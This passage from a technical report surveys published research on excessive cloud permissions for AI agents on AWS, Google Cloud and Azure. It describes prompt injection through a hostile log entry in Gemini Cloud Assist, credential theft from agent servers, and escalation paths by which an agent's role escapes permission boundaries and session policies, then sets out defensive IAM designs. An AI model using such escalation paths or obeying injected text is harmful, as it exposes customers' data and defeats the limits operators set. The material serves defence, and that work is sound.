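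| Unit 42, starter toolkit | Control of one agent with the generated role | Account-wide access to memory, images, interpreters and agents | Downloaded another agent's image and found its memory identifier | Warned against production use, then narrowed the default | Narrower since September 2026; exact permissions unpublished | Unsafe default |
| Zenity Labs, AgentCorruption | A public agent with a web tool and the default role | Older metadata service and excess permissions | One prompt led to the other agents in the account and region | Changed the metadata service, then the permissions | Both addressed; older runtimes and roles need checking | Two unsafe defaults |
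| BeyondTrust, Python SDK | Attacker-influenced package name, vulnerable SDK and an interpreter role | Inadequate checking of package names | Read the interpreter role's credentials | Issued two fixes | Fixed in version 1.18.1 | Software defect |

An update will not remove this behaviour because it is part of the design. An interpreter has to run its caller's code, and code that uses AWS needs credentials. AWS could make the risk easier to see, for example by letting developers list permitted callers on the interpreter itself, but customers would still have to treat permission to invoke the interpreter as permission to use its role.

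A software defect can be fixed in a new version, and AWS can sometimes apply the fix itself. The Hacker News' *AWS, Google, and Vercel Agent Flaws Let Attackers Trigger Tools* (2026) describes another AgentCore flaw, CVE-2026-18830, that let an authenticated caller trigger an agent's tools without the model generating a tool call. AWS fixed it in the hosted service by 31 July 2026, and customers did not have to do anything. The SDK flaws took more work to fix because each customer had to find and upgrade the applications that used the library.

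Unsafe defaults are easier to overlook. SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock 'Agent God Mode'* notes that the toolkit's role has no CVE number, the identifier security teams use to track published flaws. A company can install every update and pass every check for known vulnerabilities while its agents still have the old role. Zenity's case is borderline, since one could call the older metadata service a defect in AgentCore. But the service worked as AWS had designed it, and AWS already had a safer version.

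### Development defaults in production

AWS defends the toolkit by saying it intended the generated roles for development and testing, which is a reasonable argument. A starter toolkit is meant to get an agent running quickly, and the first deployment will fail if the role lacks a necessary permission. Only the customer knows whether an agent should be able to call other agents or share their memory. If the account contains only experiments, a compromised agent with a broad role can do little harm.

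The researchers object that developers do not reliably replace a default that works. Unit 42 says the toolkit's design put ease of deployment ahead of least privilege. Torkura argues that companies that missed the distinction between testing and production are exposed in practice. An agent that moves into production with its original role keeps working, so nothing prompts anyone to change the role. BeyondTrust says customers often extend the default roles that AWS's console creates for runtimes and harnesses, which suggests that people build real systems on them.

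None of these companies reports how many production agents use the toolkit's role, and all of them sell security products or services. The claim that the defaults reach production is plausible but unmeasured. The researchers still have the stronger argument, for reasons that don't depend on that number.

AWS added the warning after Unit 42's report, so developers who had already deployed agents with the toolkit had not seen it. AWS could also easily have made the default role narrower. The toolkit creates the agent's memory store and image repository, so it could have limited the role to those two resources without any input from the developer. It could also have left out permission to use other interpreters and agents until a developer added it. AWS already advised limiting image access to a single repository in production.

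AWS's advice to avoid the toolkit's role in production also doesn't protect production agents from a test agent in the same account. If a company writes careful roles for its customer service agents but leaves an old prototype running with the toolkit's role, anyone who takes over the prototype can read the production agents' memory. The advice is sufficient only if test agents have their own account or are reliably deleted.

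The size of the effect depends on how many agents share the account. As an invented example, suppose each of 20 agents has a 2% chance of compromise in a year, and the compromises are independent. If each agent can reach only its own memory, the chance that an attacker reads a given agent's memory is 2%. If every agent can reach every memory, it is the chance that at least one of the 20 falls:

1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33%.

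The true figure would be lower if the same attacks tend to work on the same agents, and higher if one of the 20 is a public chatbot that strangers can test repeatedly. Either way, the security of the other agents depends largely on the least protected one.

AWS has since publicly set a stricter standard. On 23 November 2026 its chief executive, Matt Garman, wrote that an agent working for an employee should have at most that employee's permissions, and that many jobs need fewer, according to Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026). The role that Unit 42 found does not meet this standard. Few employees are allowed to read every agent's conversations and download every program in an account, and a member of the public using a support agent certainly isn't. AWS also narrowed the default in September, which suggests that it no longer considered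 a warning sufficient.

At its re:Invent conference a week later, AWS announced IAM for Agents, which gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026). That should make it easier to give each agent different permissions, but someone still has to choose them. The starter toolkit already created a separate role for each agent, but the roles did not isolate the agents from one another because they all granted the same permissions.

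## Reported cases on Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure

Roles work differently on Google Cloud and Azure, but researchers have found much the same failures there as in AgentCore. The published accounts describe researchers' demonstrations and flaws that Microsoft disclosed, but no attacks on customers.

### How the identities get their permissions

Google Cloud groups a customer's resources into projects. Many of its services access those resources through service agents, which are service accounts that Google creates and manages. (They are not AI agents.) According to Google Cloud's *Service agents*, Google automatically grants each new service agent a role on the project. Because the role applies to the whole project, a service that needs one storage bucket may be able to read every bucket in the project.

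Administrators can't safely remove permissions just because they look excessive. Google Cloud's *Create and grant roles to service agents* warns that some services may not work properly if a service agent lacks its usual role. It also warns that companies that keep a separate copy of their access policies may wrongly revoke automatically granted roles because the copy doesn't include them.

Some Azure products create a managed identity and assign its roles during set-up. One is Azure SRE Agent, an assistant that diagnoses and repairs faults in a customer's Azure resources. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* says each agent automatically gets a managed identity, and the customer chooses one of two permission levels for it. Reader allows monitoring and read-only access, while Privileged adds roles that can change resources within the resource groups the customer selects.

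Microsoft says Reader is the default level. An agent at that level has to ask to use a person's permissions temporarily when it needs to make a change. A customer who chooses Privileged so that the agent can restart one container may give it more access than the task needs, such as permission to change other containers in the same group.

### From a read-only role to a service agent on Vertex AI

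Vertex AI, Google Cloud's platform for building and running AI systems, can run Ray, an open-source library that spreads a large computing job over a cluster of servers. In *Double Agent*, a report for the security company XM Cyber, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) showed that a user with the read-only Vertex AI Viewer role could open a session with full control of a cluster's main server. Google attaches a service agent to that server by default. From the session, the user could get the service agent's token and use it to read and write data in storage buckets and BigQuery, Google's data warehouse.

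In any project with a Ray cluster, every Viewer has an escalation path to the service agent, even though the two permissions involved appear only to allow listing clusters and viewing their details.

The service agent's role also includes permission to create tokens for service accounts, which would normally allow impersonation. However, a Google Cloud request needs both an IAM permission and a token with a suitable scope, which limits the services the token works with. The token from the Ray server had no scope for IAM operations, so an attacker couldn't use it to impersonate another service account.

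Shparaga and Hasson's other path goes through Agent Engine, the part of Vertex AI that hosts customers' agents. A user with aiplatform.reasoningEngines.update, the permission to update an existing agent, can change the code of one of the agent's tools, and the new code runs under a service agent the next time the agent uses that tool. The user needs no storage permissions to do this, but the service agent can read stored files, chat sessions and agents' memories across the project. This escalation works the same way as changing the code of a Lambda function that runs under a stronger role.

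Unit 42's *Double Agents*, which The Hacker News (2026) covered in March, describes a different way to reach the same service agent. The researchers deployed their own agent with a tool that returned the service agent's credentials. Unit 42 points out that developers also share ready-made agents. An attacker with no prior access to a company's project could publish an agent with a similar hidden tool and wait for the company to deploy it.

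The credentials let Unit 42 read every storage bucket in the project. The four storage permissions Unit 42 lists only allow reading and listing, so the title of this part of its report, "From Agent to Storage Admin", overstates the result.

Unit 42 also downloaded private container images that Google uses to run Agent Engine, and read deployment files in the separate, Google-managed project that hosted the agent. Google said other controls prevent a service agent from altering the production images, so an attacker could not have used this access to tamper with other customers' agents.

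Agent Engine's default scopes covered Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and customers couldn't edit them. Unit 42 did not gain access to any organisation's data in those services because the service agent had no IAM permission to use it. If an administrator later granted that permission, the scopes would not limit it.

#### Google's response and the remaining exposure

Google told Shparaga and Hasson that the services were "working as intended", but forwarded their report to its product team to decide whether a fix was needed. After Unit 42's report, Google documented more explicitly how Vertex AI uses service agents. It also changed how its Agent Development Kit deploys agents, so Unit 42's original code may no longer work. For Agent Engine, Google now advises customers to replace the default service agent with their own service account, with only the permissions the agent needs.

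Neither report says that Google narrowed the service agents' default permissions or stopped Viewers from opening a session on a Ray server. Using a customer's own service account limits what an attacker can gain through Agent Engine, but anyone who can update the agent can still use all of that account's permissions, so companies also need to limit who can update agents. Shparaga and Hasson recommend giving the two Ray cluster permissions only to people who need to use the servers.

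### A hostile log entry in Gemini Cloud Assist

Gemini Cloud Assist is an assistant in Google Cloud that summarises logs and answers questions about a customer's resources. The security company Tenable found that an outsider with no account or permissions could send a request containing hostile text to a customer's public web service, which would record the text in its logs. The assistant read the text when an engineer asked it to explain the log entry, or asked a more general question that led it to search the logs.

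The demonstration in Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025) ended with a phishing link in the assistant's summary. The engineer would have seen the injected text only if she had expanded the prompt details. If she had followed the link and entered her password, the attacker could have signed in as her, but this would have relied on deceiving her rather than on the assistant's own access.

Tenable also describes a more serious attack, in which the assistant looks up publicly exposed resources or mistakes in the customer's IAM settings and puts the results in a link to the attacker's site. Tenable says this "should be possible" because the assistant has permission to query the customer's inventory of resources, but its researchers did not demonstrate it. A successful attack would give the attacker information through the assistant's existing access, but not an identity with more permissions.

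Tenable reported the flaw on 19 December 2024, and Google said on 5 March 2025 that it had fixed it, according to the disclosure timeline in Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability*. Log summaries now show links as plain text that users can't click. This makes phishing and data theft through links harder, but it doesn't stop the model from treating text in a log as an instruction.

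### Shared and leaked identities in Azure's assistant tools

Microsoft's Azure MCP Server lets an assistant manage Azure resources. It can run on a developer's own machine or as a shared server that many people's assistants connect to. Token Security's *MCPwned* (2026) reports that the shared version made every request to Azure under the server's own identity and did not require callers to sign in. If an operations team gave the server permission to restart production machines, an intern whose laptop could reach the server over the company network could restart them too, whatever her own permissions.

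Ariel Simon, who wrote the report, also demonstrated that a caller could use one of the server's tools to run code on the server and take its credentials. An attacker with those credentials would not be limited to the operations that the server's tools offered. Simon calls this a route to taking over a customer's whole Azure environment, but this would work only if the server's identity had enough permissions. He argues that in practice it probably would, because a single identity has to serve developers, engineers and administrators, but he gives no figures from real deployments.

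Microsoft removed the vulnerable tool and the shared mode. A few weeks later it released a new shared mode that requires callers to sign in and uses on-behalf-of exchange. In the example, the intern's request would now fail unless she herself was allowed to restart the machines.

Microsoft disclosed another flaw in the server, CVE-2026-26118, on 10 March 2026. GCVE's *MSRC_CVE-2026-26118* (2026), a copy of Microsoft's advisory, says that an attacker who could interact with an agent connected to the server could make the server send a request to an outside address. The request might include the token for the server's managed identity. Zenity also used this technique, server-side request forgery, against AgentCore, but here the server could send its token directly to the attacker.

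The attacker would gain only the managed identity's permissions, not administrator access to the customer's wider environment. Microsoft knew of no attacks and fixed the flaw in versions 1.0.2 and 2.0.0-beta.17, which customers have to install themselves. This flaw appears to be separate from the one in Simon's report, which mentions no CVE number, because Microsoft credits this discovery to one of its own employees.

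#### Two flaws in Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft has also disclosed two flaws in Azure SRE Agent, but the public records contain little detail about how they worked. STAR Labs' *Azure SRE Agent* (2026) lists CVE-2026-32173, in which faulty authentication let an attacker without an account obtain information over a network. The record lists a severity score of 7.5, an official fix and no exploitation.

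The second flaw, CVE-2026-62830, is closer to privilege escalation. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-62830* (2026) lists it as published on 6 August 2026 and attributes it to a missing authorisation check that let someone who already had access gain more privileges. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-62830* (2026) gives it a score of 9.9. The rating assumes that the damage can spread beyond the agent, which would fit an assistant whose identity can change other resources. Neither record identifies which check was missing or which identity an attacker could reach, so the flaw can't be compared in detail with the others.

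Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions* describes an agent that drafts a repair but can't carry it out until an administrator approves. The agent may then act under its own managed identity, so the person who asked for the repair may not have permission to make the change themselves. The agent therefore has to prevent people who can only request repairs from approving them.

### An agent administrator who could take over other applications

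Microsoft Entra ID manages identities and sign-in for Azure customers. It represents an application in an organisation as a service principal, an identity that has permissions and can sign in with its own credentials. Entra Agent ID, a preview feature, gives AI agents identities that are a special kind of service principal.

Microsoft created the Agent ID Administrator role to manage agent identities and documented it as limited to agent-related objects. Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* reports that someone with only this role could become the owner of service principals unrelated to agents. An owner can add new credentials to a service principal and then sign in as the application. In Silverfort's demonstration, a test user took over a service principal that held the Global Administrator role, which has control over the whole organisation's Entra ID.

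No AI agent took part in the demonstration. The weakness was in the system for managing agents, and any person or program with the administrator role could have used it. Silverfort thinks Microsoft's permission check covered service principals in general when it should have covered only those that belonged to agents. An administrator might also have assigned the role without much thought, because Entra's interface did not mark it as privileged.

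About 99% of the customer organisations that Silverfort examined had at least one service principal with high privileges. Slightly more than half used agent identities, and almost half of those had more than 100. The Agent ID Administrator role was not yet widely used, so few organisations may have been exposed in practice. The figures cover only one security company's customers.

Silverfort reported the problem on 1 March 2026. Microsoft confirmed it on 26 March and finished rolling out a fix on 9 April. Silverfort published its findings on 23 April. Microsoft now blocks the role from changing the owners of service principals that don't belong to agents.

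### Who creates the identity and who can narrow it

The table compares the identities that agents use on the three platforms. The Azure entry covers SRE Agent rather than a shared Azure MCP Server, because the customer configured the identity behind that server.

| | AWS AgentCore starter toolkit | Google Vertex AI | Azure SRE Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who creates the identity | The toolkit, unless the developer supplies a role | Google | Azure, when the customer creates the agent |
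| Who chooses its first permissions | AWS, through the toolkit's default | Google | The customer, from two levels |
| How the customer can narrow it | Edit or replace the role | Use a separate service account on Agent Engine | Choose Reader and fewer resource groups |

An AWS customer can edit the toolkit's role directly because it is an ordinary role in the customer's account. Google's service agents are harder to manage because Google controls them and its services may depend on their roles. Shparaga and Hasson call them "invisible" identities, and a company that reviews only the accounts its own staff created will miss them. Azure SRE Agent has the narrowest defaults of the three, but it offers only two permission levels.

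The providers also differ in what they treat as a fault. Google described the Vertex AI behaviour as intended and mainly offered customers documentation and an alternative identity. AWS gave a similar answer about code interpreters but eventually narrowed the toolkit's default role. Microsoft changed its software in both the Entra and Azure MCP Server cases.

That doesn't necessarily make Microsoft stricter. The Entra role exceeded the limits in Microsoft's documentation, so Microsoft could hardly have called the behaviour intended. The Azure MCP Server is a better comparison, because Microsoft had documented the shared identity and still replaced it with each user's own permissions. But Simon had reported the shared identity together with a way to run code on the server, and Microsoft might have kept the design if the shared identity had been the only problem.

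## Setting a ceiling on an assistant's role

The provider chose many of the excessive permissions in these cases. A company can set its own limits, which hold even if a default is too broad or an administrator later grants too much. AWS offers several kinds of limit. They combine in a simple way while an assistant keeps the same role, but most stop applying when it assumes another.

### The layers that limit a role

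A role gets its permissions from its permissions policy, which AWS also calls an identity policy because an administrator attaches it to an identity. The other layers only limit which of those permissions the role can use.

A permissions boundary sets the maximum permissions that an identity policy can grant to a user or role. AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* gives the example of a user called Shirley, whose boundary allows storage, monitoring and virtual servers. Her only identity policy grants permission to create users. Shirley can do nothing, because the boundary doesn't allow creating users and the policy doesn't grant access to any of the three services. AWS says companies mainly use boundaries to limit the roles that developers create.

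A session policy limits a single session. The caller supplies it in the AssumeRole call, so two sessions of the same role can have different limits. A permissions boundary is attached to the role and applies to all of its sessions.

Companies with many AWS accounts can group them into an organisation and set limits centrally. A service control policy (SCP) sets the maximum permissions for every user and role in the accounts it covers, including the root user. A resource control policy (RCP) sets the maximum that anyone, including callers from outside the organisation, can do to the resources in those accounts. AWS points out that SCPs don't affect the organisation's management account, so they don't limit an assistant that runs there. AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* adds that SCPs don't affect service-linked roles, which AWS services use for their own work.

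Any of these policies can also contain an explicit denial, which overrides every permission. A boundary that leaves an action out usually blocks it too. AWS calls this an implicit denial, and a resource's own policy can sometimes override it.

### The intersection rule

In the ordinary case, an assistant can take an action only if every layer in force allows it and none denies it. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* describes this as an intersection:

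effective permissions = (I ∩ B ∩ S ∩ O) − D

Here I is the set of actions that the identity policy allows, B is what the boundary allows, S is what the session policy allows, and O is what the organisation-wide policies allow. D is the set of actions that at least one policy explicitly denies. If a company has not set one of the limits, that term is left out.

Suppose a coding assistant has a role called builder-role. The identity policy allows reading and writing storage, updating functions and assuming roles. The boundary allows all storage and log actions. The session policy allows reading storage and writing logs. The organisation-wide policies allow all of these actions, and no policy explicitly denies anything.

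| Action | Identity policy | Boundary | Session policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read storage | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Write storage | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Write logs | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Update functions | Yes | No | No | Refused |
| Assume roles | Yes | No | No | Refused |

The assistant can only read storage. An administrator may be surprised that it cannot write logs, because two of the three policies list that permission, but neither of those two can grant permissions. The assistant will be able to write logs only when someone adds the permission to the identity policy.

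### Resource policies that bypass the ceiling

Some resources, such as storage buckets and stored secrets, can have their own policies listing who may use them. Within one account, permission from either the assistant's identity policy or the resource's policy is usually enough. How the resource's policy identifies the assistant determines whether the assistant's boundary and session policy still limit that access.

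If the resource's policy lists the role, both the boundary and the session policy must allow the action. If it lists one session of the role instead, AWS grants the permission directly to that session, and an implicit denial in the boundary or session policy has no effect. AWS says the same happens when the policy admits everyone and then uses a condition to limit access to the role.

The formula for a single account therefore needs two more terms. Let R be the permissions that resource policies grant to the role, and T those that they grant directly to the session:

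effective permissions = ((((I ∪ R) ∩ B ∩ S) ∪ T) ∩ O) − D

The account in the example might also store a signing key as a secret. None of builder-role's three policies mentions secrets. If the secret's own policy grants access to builder-role, AWS still refuses the assistant's request because the boundary and session policy don't allow it. But if the secret's policy grants access to the assistant's session, the assistant can read the key. Anyone who can assume builder-role can also choose a session name that matches the one in the secret's policy, unless the role's trust policy restricts names.

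Explicit denials close this gap. In an example from AWS, a user's boundary explicitly denies access to a bucket of logs and doesn't mention the service that stores secrets. He can't access the bucket even if its policy allows him to, but a secret's own policy can let him read the secret. A company that never wants an assistant to touch certain data should therefore explicitly deny access to that data. SCPs also help, because they limit permissions from both resource policies and identity policies.

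The bypass doesn't work across accounts, where the assistant's identity policy must also allow the action. Trust policies also follow stricter rules than most resource policies. AWS's *Update a role trust policy* notes that a user listed in a role's trust policy still can't assume the role if the user's permissions boundary doesn't allow the AssumeRole call.

### What happens to the ceiling when the role changes

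In the example, builder-role can't assume another role because its boundary and session policy don't allow the call. A team might relax this for a good reason, such as letting the assistant publish releases through release-role, which already has permission to write storage and update functions. An administrator adds AssumeRole to builder-role's boundary, the team adds it to the session policy, and release-role's trust policy lists builder-role.

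After the change, the assistant can assume release-role and then update functions, which the boundary still doesn't allow, and write storage, which the session policy still doesn't allow. According to AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity*, AWS does not evaluate the policies behind the original credentials when it decides whether to allow the new session's requests. The caller "temporarily gives up its original permissions" and gets those of the role it assumed, so the limits on the caller's original permissions no longer apply either.

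| Limit | Does it apply to the release-role session? |
|---|---|
| Boundary on builder-role | No |
| Session policy on the builder-role session | No |
| Denials in builder-role's identity policy | No |
| Boundary on release-role | Yes |
| Session policy in the second AssumeRole call | Yes, if the caller supplies one |
| SCPs on the account that owns release-role | Yes |
| Denials in a bucket's own policy | Yes, if they cover release-role |

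A boundary on an assistant's role can stop the assistant from assuming other roles, but it can't limit what the assistant does after assuming one. The company has to set those limits on the target role. If release-role's trust policy doesn't admit builder-role, the call to assume it fails. If release-role has a boundary that allows only storage, the assistant can write files but can't update functions. An SCP that denies function updates throughout the account blocks them under either role. In AWS's example of the last row, a bucket policy that denies deletion to everyone overrides a role that allows it.

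SCPs work this way only within the accounts they cover. If release-role belongs to another account, the SCPs on the assistant's account can block the AssumeRole call, but the other account's SCPs govern everything the new session does there.

When an assistant passes a stronger role to a new server or changes the code of a function that has one, the resulting requests come from that execution role, so the assistant's boundary doesn't apply to them either. If a company puts a boundary on the assistant's role but not on the execution roles the assistant can reach, it limits only the requests made under the assistant's own role.

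#### Session policies depend on the caller

In its security blog post, AWS recommends session policies for agents whose code the customer controls. Each time the agent uses a tool, its code assumes a role with a session policy that allows only what the tool needs. AWS calls this the strongest enforcement model because the limits can change with every operation and the customer doesn't need a separate role for each tool.

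A session policy is an optional part of the AssumeRole call, so an agent that can also run its own code may be able to use the execution role's credentials to make the same call without one and get everything the target role allows. Session policies work well when the model can only choose among fixed tools. For an agent with a shell, it is safer to deny the agent permission to assume the target role and have a separate program assume it and hand over the narrowed credentials.

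An assistant may also be able to assume its own role a second time. This requires a trust policy that lists the role or the whole account, and a session policy that allows the call. The second session keeps the boundary, which is attached to the role, but starts without the first session's policy. AWS once let some roles assume themselves even when their trust policies didn't list them. AWS's *Announcing an update to IAM role trust policy behavior* explains how the company ended that exception, which involved about 0.0001% of roles.

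For narrowed sessions, AWS recommends a second role that can't assume the first, so that the chain ends after one step. Another option is a trust policy condition that only the first call can meet, such as one that requires the identifier AWS attaches to requests made with a Lambda function's original credentials. Requests from a later session lack this identifier, so AWS doesn't let that session assume the role.

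Customers don't control the code of ready-made assistants such as Kiro and Claude Code, so they can't add session policies to the assistants' calls. AWS advises them to set limits beforehand with a narrow role that has a permissions boundary, and with service control policies (SCPs).

### A reference design

A company can combine these limits into a set of six measures for a coding assistant that builds and tests software. Each measure blocks some legitimate work.

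| Measure | Escalation edge it removes | Work it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| A dedicated role for each assistant and task | Edges that only other tasks need | Jobs that span several tasks |
| A separate development account | Edges into production, unless a production role or resource admits the account | Repairs to live systems |
| No permission to edit IAM | Changes to policies and trust policies, and new keys or passwords for other users | Deployments that create their own roles |
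| iam:PassRole limited to named roles | Passing a stronger role to a new resource | Use of a new service before its role exists |
| Trust policies that exclude agent sessions | Direct and chained role assumption | Tasks that need stronger access for a short time |
| Short sessions | None | Jobs that outlast a session |

#### A role for each assistant and task

An assistant that investigates errors needs to read logs, and one that updates a website needs to edit function code. If both use the same role, text planted in a log can lead to a code change. With separate roles, the session that reads the log has no permission to change the code.

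AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends a boundary on every agent role. The assistant's role should be separate from the developer's, because a boundary on hers would also restrict her own work. But a separate role does little to limit the assistant if her administrator credentials remain on the machine where it runs. The company therefore needs to run the assistant in an environment that contains only the credentials for the assistant's role.

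If each assistant has a separate role for each task, four assistants that each perform five tasks need 20 roles, and someone has to maintain all of them. Session policies would require fewer roles, but they are a weaker limit on an assistant that can assume a role without a session policy. A reasonable compromise is to create separate roles for tasks with very different risks, such as reading logs and changing code, and to use session policies for smaller differences.

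#### A development account without a path to production

An assistant working in a separate development account can delete and rebuild servers without affecting customers. It can assume a production role only if its own permissions allow it to and the role's trust policy admits the development account or a role in that account. If the production role is meant for a human tester, the trust policy should list the tester's role rather than the whole development account.

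An SCP on the development account can also block every role in the account from calling AssumeRole on roles outside it. This is stronger than the same denial on the assistant's role, which would stop applying as soon as the assistant assumed another role in the account. Humans who work in the account lose the same access, so they need another way into production or an exception in the policy.

The main drawback is that the assistant can't investigate faults that occur only in production until an engineer copies logs or data into the development account. The engineer may also have to remove customers' details. SCPs can also block work that nobody meant to stop. AWS strongly recommends testing SCPs on one account or a few at a time, so that a mistake doesn't lock people out of services they need.

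#### No permission to edit IAM

If an assistant gives its own role an identity policy that allows everything, the role can still do only what its permissions boundary allows. But this protection fails if the assistant can remove the boundary or edit the policy that defines it. The boundary also doesn't protect against changes to another role's trust policy. Denying all IAM edits is simpler, and an SCP can do this for every agent role in the account.

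Denying IAM edits breaks tools that create roles automatically. AWS's starter toolkit for AgentCore, for example, requires permission to create roles and attach policies to them. A developer can supply an existing execution role for the agent, but AWS says the toolkit always creates another role when it deploys through CodeBuild, its default method. With those edits denied, a person has to create the roles or run the deployment.

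Some companies will want an assistant to create roles anyway, because the infrastructure it builds needs them. They can adapt an example from AWS, in which an administrator called María delegates the creation of users to a colleague called Zhang:

1. María writes a boundary for all new users.
2. She allows Zhang to create users only if he attaches this boundary.
3. She denies him permission to edit the boundary or remove it from anyone.
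4. She gives Zhang a boundary of his own, which enforces these rules and otherwise allows only a fixed list of IAM and monitoring tasks.

When Zhang forgets to attach the boundary, AWS refuses to create the user. For an assistant, María would write the same rules for roles.

The example has two weaknesses that matter more for an assistant than for a trusted colleague. Zhang can create a user with access to storage that he can't access himself, and AWS acknowledges that María "effectively trusts Zhang" with that access. The boundary for new roles should therefore exclude anything the company would withhold from the assistant. Zhang can also reset passwords and create access keys for any user except María. If the account had a second administrator, Zhang could act as that person, so an assistant should not have these permissions.

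#### Named roles for iam:PassRole

A fixed list of roles is safer than a name prefix like the one in the toolkit's policy, because a new role can't join the list just by having the right name. Every role on the list should have a boundary, since the assistant can use a role's permissions by controlling the code that runs under it. If no listed role fits a service the assistant needs, it has to wait for an administrator.

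If the assistant's task is to edit functions that already have a role, none of the six measures completely removes that escalation path, so the company still has to limit which functions the assistant can edit and what their roles allow. A development account helps if none of its functions has access to production. For code interpreters, the company can use the SCP that Sonrai Security proposed, which blocks everyone except an approved agent from invoking a particular interpreter.

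#### Trust policies that keep agents out

If a forgotten trust policy in the same account lists builder-role, the assistant can still assume the role that policy is attached to, even after AssumeRole is removed from the assistant's identity policy. An explicit denial of AssumeRole in the assistant's boundary prevents this.

Stronger roles should list the people and services that need them. If a trust policy has to admit a whole account, an administrator can add an explicit denial for the agent roles. A denial by name won't cover agent roles created later, so the administrator has to update it for each new assistant. Account-wide trust lets new employees get access without an edit to every role, so a company that gives it up will have more requests to handle.

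A trust policy that lists only the principals that need the role also keeps out assistants that nobody has assessed. It still works if someone loosens the limits on builder-role, as the team did to let the assistant publish releases.

#### Short sessions

AWS recommends sessions of 15 to 60 minutes for agents. Short sessions limit how long stolen credentials can be used, but they don't remove any escalation paths, because an assistant that can assume a stronger role can do so as soon as its session starts.

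A job that outlasts its session has to renew its credentials or start again. The company can have a separate program renew them for a known job and stop when the job ends. If the assistant can renew its own session indefinitely, the expiry time does little to limit the assistant.

### Equivalents on Google Cloud and Azure

Google Cloud's deny policies block chosen permissions for chosen principals across an organisation, a folder of projects or a single project. Principal access boundary policies limit which resources a principal can reach. Credential Access Boundaries, like session policies, narrow a single short-lived token, but they work only for Cloud Storage. When a principal impersonates a service account, Google Cloud treats the resulting requests as coming from the service account, so a deny policy that covers only the original caller doesn't limit those requests. The company therefore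 also has to control who can create tokens for the service account.

Azure has no direct equivalent of a permissions boundary. Administrators limit a managed identity mainly by giving it narrow roles over a small scope, such as one resource group. Azure Policy can block certain changes to resources regardless of who requests them. Azure's deny assignments override role assignments, but customers can't create them directly. When administrators let someone else assign roles, they can add conditions that restrict which roles that person may assign and to whom. A separate project on Google Cloud or a separate subscription on Azure can serve the same purpose as a separate development account on AWS.

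## Working out which permissions a task needs

Permissions boundaries and the other limits enforce the maximum permissions a company sets, but someone has to decide what those should be. For a conventional program, a developer can list the cloud operations in the source code and grant permission for those. An assistant chooses its operations while it works, so no such list exists when an administrator writes its policy.

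### Why one fixed set rarely fits

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub. The assistant needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. A common type of access token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can access. A token that allows only reading that repository would suit this task, but the user may next ask the assistant to fix a failing build, which means changing code. Permissions that cover everything the assistant might do will be too broad for most of its tasks.

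Even a single known task may have no smallest set of permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, counts one grant as smaller than another only if it allows some of the other's operations and no others. Xu built tasks from the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. For 3.2% of the Google tasks and about 30% of those on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's workplace services, at least two different grants were sufficient and no smaller grant was. For example, a program can read the details of a BigQuery project with a grant that allows 286 operations, 144 of which change something, or with one that allows 565 operations, 61 of which change something. An administrator has to decide whether the wider access or the greater ability to make changes is the more serious risk.

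This should happen less often on AWS, where a customer can write a policy that lists individual actions. The harder problem there is finding out which actions to list.

| Method | Evidence | Available | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse the code | Calls to cloud services in the source code | Before deployment | Misses calls that it can't trace |
| Observe and trim | Permissions the role has used | After deployment | Removes permissions that rare tasks need |
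| Have a model write the policy | A description, a list of requests or a code repository | Before deployment | Allows too much or too little |

### Measuring excess permissions from source code

Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026), in *Permissions on the Loose*, analysed 789 open-source applications on AWS Lambda, containing 1,293 functions. These were ordinary applications, not AI agents. Their program, PrivLess, infers the permissions each function needs:

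1. It builds a reference table that matches operations in AWS's programming libraries to the permissions they require, using AWS's documentation, code and ready-made policies.
2. It follows the code from each function's starting point and records every request to an AWS service.
3. It looks up the permissions for each request, including its parameters. Reading an old version of a file, for example, requires a different permission from reading the current one.
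4. It drops any inferred permission that the developer never granted. It also restores some granted permissions that the analysis may have missed, but only for services the function already uses.
5. It counts everything else the developer granted as excess.

The developers had granted the applications 538,390 permissions in total. PrivLess found that the applications needed 1,896, so 99.65% of the granted permissions were excess. Most of the excess comes from wildcards, because PrivLess counts every action a wildcard covers. The 184 applications with wildcard permissions held about 98% of all the permissions granted. The median application had nine permissions and needed one, and 47.7% of applications had more than they needed.

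Some of the excess permissions would help an attacker take over another role. Yeboah-Duako and Datta found permissions they class as privilege escalation in 93 applications, only 19 of which needed them. They report this as 18.8% of applications, but 93 of 789 is 11.8%. The averages in their introduction also differ from those in their results, though the totals above match the results.

In a restaurant ordering application, one wildcard for AWS's deployment service accounted for 517 of 570 permissions, although no function used that service. The developers had apparently given the running program permissions that only the deployment process needed. The same can happen when an assistant both writes and deploys software under one role.

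#### Errors and omissions

To test the reduced policies, Yeboah-Duako and Datta tried to run five of the applications under both the original and the reduced permissions. One would not deploy. In the other four, 29 of 31 functions behaved the same way under both policies on a local imitation of AWS, and 21 of 31 did on AWS itself. Deployment problems explain nine of the ten differences on AWS. Both totals include six functions that failed under both policies, so 23 functions worked with the reduced permissions on the local imitation and 15 worked on AWS.

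The one confirmed error came from a call made through a third-party library, which PrivLess could not trace. PrivLess also misses requests that a program sends directly over the web without AWS's libraries. Missed calls and requests make the excess look larger than it is, and a policy that omits the permissions they need can break the application. Some of the permissions restored in step 4 may be unnecessary, which would make the excess look smaller than it is.

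The threat model assumes an attacker who has taken over a function. It leaves out malicious developers, attacks on AWS infrastructure and policies attached to resources. Leaving out resource policies matters most for an assistant's role, because a storage bucket's own policy can grant access that would not show up in an analysis of the role.

### From source code to a policy with IAM Policy Autopilot

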